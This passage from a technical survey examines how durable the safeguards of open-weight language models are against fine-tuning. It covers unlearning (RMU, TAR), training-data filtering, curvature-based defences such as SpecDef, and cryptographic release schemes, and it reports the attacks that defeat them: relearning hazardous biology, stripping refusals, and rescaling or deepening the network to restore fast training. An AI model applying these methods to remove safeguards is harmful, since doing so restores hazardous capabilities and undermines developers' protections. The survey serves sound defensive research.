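For a language model, the source domain is benign use, and the target domain is hazardous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests. Hazardous knowledge fits the theory better because researchers can test it with multiple-choice questions. The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. They cover expert knowledge close to dangerous material but not itself dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a target error of 0.75. Source error is usually the error rate on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

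*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 70.5% of the biology questions and 67.3% of the unrelated questions right. Its target error ε_T is therefore 0.295, its source error ε_S is 0.327, and λ* is at most their sum, 0.622. With λ* set to that maximum, the classical bound on target error is 0.327 + 0.622 = 0.949 before adding the term for the distance between the domains.

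A test score is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model can therefore lower its target error from 0.75 to 0.54 with a trick it could learn from any exam. The domain also depends on what else is in the prompt. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained knew little hazardous biology but did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A bound for the questions alone doesn't cover questions that come with such a passage.

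Compliance is harder to fit into the theory because a harmful request has no single correct answer. We can label each response as compliance or refusal, but then a useless answer counts the same as a useful one.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model can fail on a hazardous question because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know the answer. If we count refusals as errors, a model that always refuses has a target error of 1, while one that guesses randomly among four options has an expected target error of 0.75. The refusing model looks more restricted, but it may know the answers. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that this is common, and that adversaries who fine-tune a model often remove its refusals without teaching it anything new.

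O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can durably remove precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. They doubt that it can remove tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which don't require precise knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text fit this view, since some of the resulting models resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones.

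A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content out of their models' training data, then taught the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with individual medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often than before. The model trained without whole medical documents learned this poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal training mainly requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a text is harmful.

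### Unlearning

RMU, one of the strongest unlearning methods, fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces features resembling a random vector, while ordinary text produces the same features as before. If every hazardous question produced identical features, no new head could tell right answers from wrong ones, but an adversary can change the features as well as the head.

In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Llama's biology score from 70.5% to 31.2%, while its score on unrelated subjects fell only from 67.3% to 65.8%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the biology score to 64.9% on average, reversing 86% of the drop.

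Rathi and Radford saw the same thing with medical text. At release, their RMU models had a much higher target loss than their filtered models, but they recovered faster, with the loss falling steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each of 750 training steps, TAR simulates attacks by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, and measures how much hazardous knowledge the attacked versions have. It then adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective. A second part of the objective preserves the model's features and predictions on ordinary text. SOPHON, the earlier method for image models, uses much the same idea.

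It would take a lot of compute to calculate exactly how a change in the original weights affects the model after 64 steps of fine-tuning. TAR therefore treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that results depended heavily on how they measured the attacker's failure. When they trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss was low again in later steps. Training the model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

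They then tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy in percent, where 25% is chance.

| WMDP subject | No safeguard | TAR, as released | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

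These results are impressive, but TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. In the biology experiment, that accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. The classical inequality doesn't require such a loss. RMU, using the same model architecture, produced almost the same biology score at release and lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by only 1.5 points. Making the restriction last may require the extra loss, or the loss may come from a training method that someone could improve. Some of TAR's resistance may also come from general damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model very resistant to tampering, but useless.

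Averaging over attacks also favors the defense, since an adversary needs only one attack that works. The paper reports that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a few parameters, and against some learning rates (the size of each training update) not used in its training.

TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% of the time against an ordinary model trained to refuse. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The weaker protection of refusals fits the distinction between hiding a skill and removing it, although the two experiments also differed in their training data and number of training steps.

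SEAM, a later method, is meant to ensure that fine-tuning a model to be more harmful also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. According to Kuo and colleagues, it does this by training the model until the gradient for imitating harmful answers and the gradient for doing ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. In a re-evaluation published in May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks without fine-tuning could get harmful answers from models protected by either TAR or SEAM.

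### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the hazardous material in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the smaller set used in the last phase of training. In a weaker version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase and put some back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

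The filtered models scored at chance on a version of the biology test that doesn't show the answer options together, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which alters a finished model so that hazardous text produces features unrelated to the original ones.

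Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps still takes little compute. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They think getting good data would be harder. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This fits the earlier model of an absent skill made of many separate pieces, but nobody has measured how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, held up when they fine-tuned the model and also put the relevant passage in the prompt.

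Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of training data. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

These figures describe the models as released. To measure durability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text until it matched an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Token filtering was therefore about nine times as effective as document filtering when measured by relearning, compared with over 200 times for the models as released. The filtered models had already learned English and a good deal of biology, so relearning medicine presumably took much less training than the as-released figure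 suggests. As models grew, relearning also took a smaller share of the original training computation, though the share fell faster for RMU than for filtering.

The 1.5-times advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues report. This may be because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and competing safeguards. The choice of learning rate may also have contributed, since Rathi and Radford picked the rate at which each model recovered fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe using a single rate in their attacks.

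### How much depends on the learning rate

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared these safeguards on the WMDP biology test at several learning rates. All the models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct except the Deep Ignorance model, which has its own architecture. ELM is another unlearning method. Each cell gives the average number of fine-tuning steps, followed by the final accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Lowest learning rate | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
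|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 93 steps (60.7%) | 20 steps (62.9%) | 10 steps (60.9%) |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps (60.7%) | 23 steps (62.1%) | 20 steps (67.1%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 steps (55.8%) | 30 steps (63.4%) | 23 steps (65.1%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 steps (30.7%) | 66 steps (63.8%) | 66 steps (61.8%) |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | not reported | 510 steps (47.6%) | 126 steps (61.8%) |

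Each count stops when the model scores above 60% or diverges, meaning its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. Runs that reached neither outcome seem to have ended at 510 steps. A low count can therefore mean either that the attack succeeded or that it ruined the model, and only the final accuracy shows which. None of the models in the table diverged, but SpecDef, the paper's own method, resists fine-tuning by making the model diverge.

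At the lowest learning rate, TAR appears to resist fine-tuning almost completely, with accuracy rising only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, accuracy reached 63.8% in about 66 steps. An adversary can easily try several rates, so the set R(h₀, B) from the first section has to include the models produced at all of them.

The unprotected model starts at 48.2%, so it also has to improve to pass 60%, and it too learns slowly at the lowest rate. TAR took about 3.3 times as many steps as the unprotected model at the middle rate, 6.6 times at the highest, and more than 5.5 times at the lowest. The counts are small, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest TAR slows relearning by a factor of roughly three to seven at each learning rate and seems unbreakable only where every model learns slowly. For ELM, the factor was between 1.2 and 2.

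A model's accuracy at release was a poor guide to how long its restriction lasted. Of the four restricted models, ELM had the lowest accuracy at release, below chance, and recovered fastest, while the filtered model had the highest and recovered most slowly. Any formula that infers durability from the target error at release would get this order backwards. The filtered model's result calls for some caution because it is a different and generally weaker model than Llama, and the fair comparison is with an unfiltered model of the same kind. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues later made that comparison and dispute that filtering itself slowed relearning.

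The filtered model's recovery in about 126 steps at the highest rate is also hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps. The two teams scored biology knowledge differently. O'Brien and colleagues dropped test items that other models could answer without seeing the question, so guessing may have affected their scores less. Even so, their result applies only to the attacks they ran, not to every attack of up to 10,000 steps.

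### Do similar data do more damage?

People who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an accident risk of open-weight models. Domain adaptation theory seems to predict that data resembling the hazardous material will undo a safeguard fastest, if what a model learns carries over better between similar domains.

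For refusals, we can work out what the theory guarantees. Let F be the set of harmless requests used for fine-tuning, let T be the harmful requests, and let d be the divergence between them for a class that includes a model that always complies. By the definition of d, the fine-tuned model h satisfies

Pr[h complies on T] ≥ Pr[h complies on F] − d/2.

If d/2 = 0.10 and h complies with 99% of the harmless requests, it must also comply with at least 89% of the harmful ones. So fine-tuning on data close enough to the harmful requests is certain to destroy the safeguard.

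But the released model's behavior shows that d is usually large. Suppose the released model complied with 98% of the requests in F and 5% of those in T. Then d/2 is at least 0.93, and the guaranteed minimum rate of compliance with T after fine-tuning is at most 0.99 − 0.93 = 0.06, close to the original 5%. So when F consists of harmless requests that the model already answers, the theory doesn't guarantee any damage to the safeguards. The guarantee can be much higher only if F contains many requests that the released model would refuse. This agrees with *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which found that whether harmless data weaken a model's safety depends on which behavior the training changes, not only on what the data contain.

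The looser prediction, that damage increases with similarity, has mixed support. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2 models to refuse harmful requests, using safety examples whose features were either similar or dissimilar to those of a later fine-tuning task. They then fine-tuned the models on that task and counted unsafe answers. With 5,000 safety examples, 44.7% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on general instructions if the safety examples were similar to the task, and 39.7% if they were dissimilar. For conversation summarizing, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%.

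The largest difference that Hsiung and colleagues highlight between similar and dissimilar safety data is 10.33 percentage points, for the 13-billion-parameter model on the summarizing task. But the versions of that model trained on similar safety data were already about six points less safe before fine-tuning. When the 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on openly harmful examples, the order reversed, with 67.0% unsafe answers for similar safety data and 69.7% for dissimilar. With only 1,000 safety examples, fine-tuning on general instructions led to more unsafe answers when the safety examples were chosen at random (56.3%) than when they were similar to the task (48.3%), although a random selection should be less similar to the task than the similar set and more similar than the dissimilar one. The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the task.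 Using all of the roughly 7,700 examples reduced unsafe answers after the same task to 32.3%.

It also isn't obvious what kind of similarity should count. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then tried to bring back those ten full names by training the model on two kinds of harmless data: questions about other facts on the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and questions about the full names of different authors. Training on different authors' names consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one case it restored names after a few updates, while training on other facts about the forgotten authors restored none even after many.

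The prediction holds here if distance is measured between the model's features, because the features of the same-format questions were much closer to those of the forgotten questions, and the gradients were closer too. It fails if distance means difference in topic, so a developer who screened fine-tuning data by topic would have let the more damaging data through.

According to Yoon and colleagues, this happened because the unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is," more than the names themselves. Training on the same phrasing about other people restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names stayed forgotten after 50 unlearning steps, and the model kept more of its other abilities.

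They also rechecked an earlier benchmark that had found more recovery from data closer in topic. The datasets differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. With equal steps, most of the advantage of the closer topics disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text led to about as much recovery as descriptions of the character. The classical upper bound allows for this, since it doesn't limit how well a model can do after training on unrelated data.

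The clearest evidence that distance doesn't explain whether safeguards survive comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They fine-tuned their filtered models and their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Both kinds of model had the same fine-tuning data, biology test and basic architecture, so the distance between the fine-tuning and test inputs was also the same. But the circuit-broken models had learned the biology before anyone suppressed it, while the filtered models had mostly never seen it. Wikipedia text could disturb a safeguard, but it contained little that would teach a model the missing biology.

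## Would a bound on information or training speed work better?

The distance between domains couldn't explain why filtering survived O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on Wikipedia but circuit breaking didn't. A certificate based on a measurement of the weights might do better. Researchers have considered two such measurements: how much information the model retains about the restricted task, and how fast training can change what the model does.

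### What a certificate has to cover

A certificate, as the first section explained, is a lower bound on the hitting time, the number of updates an attack needs to reach a chosen target loss. In the formal version by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, an attack A specifies which weights to train, the optimizer, the step sizes and how to sample the examples. Write τ(θ, A) for its hitting time on the released weights θ, and let γ(θ) be some property of those weights, such as the information they contain. A certificate is then a function B that satisfies

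B(γ(θ)) ≤ min τ(θ, A), over all attacks A in a specified family,

for every release in the class it covers.

Adding an attack to the family can only lower the right-hand side. For example, the TAR model in the previous section seemed unbreakable at one learning rate but relearned in about 66 updates at another, so a certificate that covers both rates can guarantee at most about 66 updates. The left-hand side depends on the weights only through γ, so two releases with the same γ get the same certificate, which has to hold for the one that recovers faster.

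Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, count an attack as successful only if it raises the forbidden capability above one threshold and keeps ordinary performance above another. They reason that if an attacker wrecks the model to get the capability, it may have come mostly from the new data. This condition makes a guarantee easier to achieve, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who want only the forbidden capability.

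### No information, and recovery in one step

Removing all information about the restricted task from a model's features doesn't guarantee slow recovery, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove using a model with a single weight. Removing it means that the mutual information between the features and the correct label is zero, so no new head or lookup table can do better than guessing from how common each label is.

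The model is f(x) = wx. The input x is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is y = x. The developer releases the model with w = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input and reveals nothing about the answer. Since x² = 1, the squared loss is

½(wx − x)² = ½(w − 1)².

The gradient of this loss is w − 1, which is −1 at release. One update with step size 1 moves w from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. So B(0) can't exceed 1 for any family that includes this attack, which makes the certificate uninformative.

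It is normal for the input to already contain the answer, so this is not a strong objection. A drawing of a cat contains the information that it shows a cat, whatever a network does with it, and a pretrained network's lower layers may already compute features that make the cat easy to recognize. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested this by freezing a small language model, Pythia-160M, and training one matrix on top of it to sort news articles into four categories. The matrix started at zero, so its output was the same for every article. In the fastest version, it passed 70% accuracy after a median of one update.

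Filtering achieves zero information in another sense. If a developer leaves out a set of harmful documents drawn independently of the rest, the weights contain no information about that particular set. They may still contain plenty of knowledge that makes the harmful task easy to learn, because other documents teach the same chemistry. Perfect filtering could even produce the one-weight model, if w started at 0 and training on permitted data changed only other weights, and fine-tuning would still take one step.

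Even when the weights do contain information about a harmful example, the amount doesn't determine the hitting time. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and is also its output, and each training update moves it halfway toward the label. One harmful example has the label 1 or −1, and the others have the label 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If ten ordinary examples follow it, the weight ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The weight's sign reveals the harmful label in both cases, so the information is exactly one bit. If an adversary then fine-tunes on the harmful example, with each update moving the weight a tenth of the way to the label, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes 12 updates in the first case and 19 in the second.

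### One function, many speeds

Different weights can compute the same function but train at very different speeds, so you can't tell from a released model's outputs how fast it will train. Let f(x) = abx, with the same task as before. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model always outputs 0, and one update with step size 1 raises a to 1 and solves the task. With a = 0 and b = 0, the model also always outputs 0, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

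In one intermediate case, b = 0.1 and the adversary trains only a. With a step size of 1, each update closes 1% of the remaining gap between ab and 1, so it takes 230 updates to close 90% of the initial gap. With a step size of 100, one update closes the whole gap. The slow version therefore delays only an adversary who keeps the step size that suited the fast version.

In general, let T be any change to the weights that leaves the function the same. If T also leaves γ unchanged, as it does when γ measures the information in the model's outputs, then

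B(γ(θ)) ≤ min τ(T(θ), A), over all such changes T.

So the certificate can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest version of the model. It could still be useful if every version were slow.

Many different sets of weights give a language model the same output. For example, an attention head, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier word counts, multiplies a vector called the query by another called the key. Multiplying the query weights by eight and dividing the key weights by eight leaves these products, and so the model's output, unchanged. But plain gradient descent then trains the model as if the step size were 64 times smaller for the query weights and 64 times larger for the key weights.

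Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried such a rescaling on a small BERT language model that they had trained to forget two categories of news. In one run, relearning the categories took 280 updates before the rescaling and 25 after it. The pretrained model, which had no training on those categories, learned them faster than the models that had learned and then unlearned them, in about 75 updates on average compared with 252. But it was much worse at the permitted categories.

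### The filtered models, rescaled

The most disputed test applies this idea to the Deep Ignorance models, which had been the best evidence that a restriction can last. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered versions on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and held out 100 more. They trained all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent at one learning rate for 293 updates, or one pass through the questions. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the medians in the last column.

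| Model | Query scaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | none | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 times larger | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 24 times smaller | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learns more slowly than the unfiltered one. With rescaling, it matches the unfiltered model on the training questions, although rescaling adds no data and doesn't change its answers at release. In the last row, an unfiltered model seems more resistant than the filtered one.

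Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts" of how the developers happened to represent the model, and that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and say their result doesn't make filtering useless.

The narrower conclusion is better supported. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered model on held-out questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone is about five points, so the true gap could be zero or twice as large. The comparison is also uneven because nobody tried to speed up the unfiltered model. A fair test would compare the fastest version of each, by the paper's own argument. The three runs differ only in the order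 of the examples. An optimizer that adapts its step sizes would also respond differently to rescaling.

The attack also differs from those O'Brien and colleagues ran, which trained on biology text for up to 10,000 steps. So the test gives good reason to doubt that a recovery gap at one learning rate measures what filtering removed, but it gives little evidence about how much filtering helps against a long attack. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed filtering among the most durable defenses available, reasoning that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. This is true, but an adversary can teach the model that capability, and the question here is how long that takes.

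### How curvature limits training speed

If training speed is what matters, a developer could try to control it directly. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. Take a loss with two weights,

½(10,000a² + b²).

The best setting is a = b = 0. An update with step size η multiplies a by 1 − 10,000η and b by 1 − η. If η is larger than 0.0002, a grows in magnitude with every update and training diverges. At or below that step size, b shrinks by at most 0.02% per update. Starting from b = 1 and a tiny nonzero a, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes about 9,800 updates. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single update with step size 1 would reduce the loss to zero.

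SpecDef, a method by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, applies this principle to real networks. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) by a large number, then adds layers that cancel the stretching. The model's answers stay the same, but the largest curvature of the loss increases. In principle, any step size small enough for stable training is then so small that rounding makes the updates useless.

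In tests of SpecDef on an unlearned Llama model, a multiplier of 10,000 made every fine-tuning run diverge within about ten updates, at all five learning rates. Scores on general benchmarks changed by a point or less. But SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, and a multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. With the Muon optimizer, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average number of updates to recovery from 316 to 140 at one learning rate.

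### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

To connect curvature to a number of updates, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use a classical result about Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best worst-case speed of any method that uses only gradients. For a convex loss with curvature of at most L, the number of updates is

k = √(2LR²/ε) − 1,

where R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε is how close the final loss must be to the minimum. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, a curvature of 1 gives √200 − 1, or about 13 updates. A curvature of 10,000 gives √2,000,000 − 1, or about 1,413.

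It is tempting to conclude that SpecDef forces an attacker to make 1,413 updates instead of 13. The paper even calls the formula a "lower bound" on k. But the proof starts from an upper bound on the loss after k updates,

loss − minimum ≤ 2LR²/(k + 1)²,

and finds the k at which the right-hand side equals ε. So 1,413 updates are enough, and fewer might be too. The two-weight loss gives an example. Start at a = 1 and b = 0, which is a distance of 1 from the best setting, and use a step size of 0.0001. The first update takes a to 0 and the loss to its minimum. The curvature is 10,000 and the formula gives 1,413, but the attacker needs one.

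Nesterov's formula has a corresponding lower bound for some convex losses with many weights, where every method that uses only gradients needs roughly as many updates as the formula gives. Like the earlier results about sample size, this is a minimax result, so it has the same limitation. A developer would have to prove that the adversary's loss is one of the hard ones and that the adversary starts from a bad point.

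The adversary can also change the loss. In the two-weight example, if we measure a in units 100 times smaller, the curvature becomes 1 in both directions and a single update is enough from any starting point. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove something similar about their own method. If M is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the network k times as deep, without changing the function. If M is a billion and k is 4, the reduced value is about 178.

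The resources the attacker needs therefore grow linearly with the number of layers, but only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. After SpecDef altered one layer of the Llama model with a multiplier of a billion, adding three layers was enough to restore relearning within 30 updates. For a smaller model with every layer altered and a multiplier of ten million, the attack raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

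Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions, any method that raises curvature without limit while preserving the function has to work through the weight matrices, so the same attack applies to all such methods. They conclude that controlling training speed can't provide security against a capable attacker, though it may keep ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident.

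### Limiting the attacker's progress

A real certificate needs an upper limit on how much each update can achieve. For a convex loss, there is a simple one. An update with step size η lowers the loss by at most η times the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds G during the attack, and the loss has to fall by Δ, the attacker needs at least

Δ / (ηG²)

updates. With Δ = 2, η = 0.01 and G = 0.5, that is 800. This is the right kind of bound, because no choice of starting point can make the number smaller.

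*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proves a more detailed version that combines the gradient lengths with the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The paper argues that a large condition number isn't enough to slow an attacker, and that the loss must also be nearly flat around the released weights. (The published formula leaves out the gradient at the released weights, and without that term the one-update example above would violate the bound.) The theorem assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, which isn't true of neural networks. The bound also depends on the gradient at every later step of the attack, but a developer can measure only the gradient at release.

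A loss that is flat at the starting point guarantees very little on its own. If the earlier model f(x) = abx is released with a = b = 0.01 and trained with a step size of 0.1, the first update raises ab by only about 0.00002. At that pace, ab would take over 40,000 updates to reach 0.9. It actually takes 59, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the updates get larger as both weights grow.

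Li, Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on progress, and theirs doesn't need a convex loss. Under their bound, one small update can raise the forbidden score by at most a constant times the step size times the length of the gradient in the directions that affect the score, plus a term that becomes negligible for small steps. They show that two models with identical outputs can have very different gradients in those directions, a problem that also defeats certificates based on information. Their analysis covers only a single update, so it can't rule out the acceleration in the last example.

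Their method trains the model so that forbidden material switches off many of its neurons, which then pass on almost no gradient. In a preliminary experiment, they used one set of facts to predict which parts of the network would change most when it learned other facts about the same people. Blocking gradients in the 10% of parts predicted to change most reduced learning by 24%. The prediction was clearly useful, but most of the learning still happened.

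### Immunization needs the domains to differ

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, by Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), comes closest to combining training speed with a distance between domains. They call a model immunized if its features make the condition number much larger for the harmful task and no larger for the permitted one, while performance on the permitted task stays about the same. Their theory covers adversaries who train a new linear head on fixed linear features with squared loss.

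Suppose the inputs have two features, with variances of 16 and 1 in the permitted data and 1 and 16 in the harmful data. Both tasks start with a condition number of 16. If the developer multiplies the second feature by four, its variance grows by a factor of 16 in both domains. The permitted variances become 16 and 16, for a condition number of 1, and the harmful variances become 1 and 256, for a condition number of 256.

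This works only because the two domains vary differently. If the harmful variances were the same as the permitted ones, or a fixed multiple of them, any change to the features would affect both condition numbers equally. Zheng, Bai and colleagues describe the obstacle more broadly, as the case where the domains' main directions of variation line up. But the method can still work in that case. With permitted variances of 100 and 1 and harmful variances of 4 and 1, making the second feature ten times larger lowers the permitted condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 4 to 25.

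Condition numbers, like the divergence d, depend on the inputs but not on the labels. By either measure, a developer can't restrict one domain and spare the other if their inputs look the same. A favorable value of either also doesn't prove that recovery is hard. In the setting of this theory, an adversary doesn't need gradient descent, because fitting a linear head with squared loss has an exact solution that takes no training steps.

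### Guarantees from cryptography

Divergence bounds assume nothing about how an adversary computes. They hold for every hypothesis in the class, including ones that nobody could find, which is one reason they guarantee so little. Bounds on training speed assume a particular kind of optimizer, and an adversary can switch to another. Cryptography assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard for any feasible computation. A proof then shows that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the distance between domains or the choice of optimizer.

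Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, define what a security proof would have to show when a developer releases a disguised version of a model's weights. In one definition, an adversary receives the disguised weights and tries to produce a close copy of the originals. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of succeeding. They also tested TaylorMLP, a published scheme without such a proof, and recovered its hidden weights.

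Even a secure scheme of this kind might not preserve a restriction. Yang, Tang and colleagues define security as preventing an adversary from recovering the original weights, running the model with less computation than the developer intended, or learning which of two sets of weights the developer started from. This definition doesn't cover fine-tuning the released model or training a student model on its answers. They point out that an adversary with enough computing time could distill the released model into a more efficient one.

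Program obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its outputs, is a better match for the problem. In the strongest form, the obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. This is impossible in general, according to *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025), a paper about quantum circuits. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

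Obfuscation would directly address the problem that many sets of weights can compute the same function. Suppose a restricted model and some model of the same size that never had the skill give exactly the same answer to every input. After obfuscation, an efficient attack would have to work about equally often on both, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. Any trace of the skill left in the restricted model would then not help the attacker. The requirement that the two models agree on every input, including jailbreak prompts, is demanding. The guarantee is also only relative, so if the skill is easy to teach to a model that never had it, obfuscation doesn't make it harder.

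Current proposals for language models are more modest. Deep-Lock encrypts a model's parameters so that only someone with the key can modify it, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes it as promising but at an early stage. Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet demonstrated cryptographic or hardware-based protection on a frontier-scale model. If a user's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, the user may be able to copy them then, so the guarantee depends on the hardware. Methods that compute on encrypted weights avoid this problem and have proofs under standard assumptions, but Yang, Tang and colleagues note that these methods are orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally.
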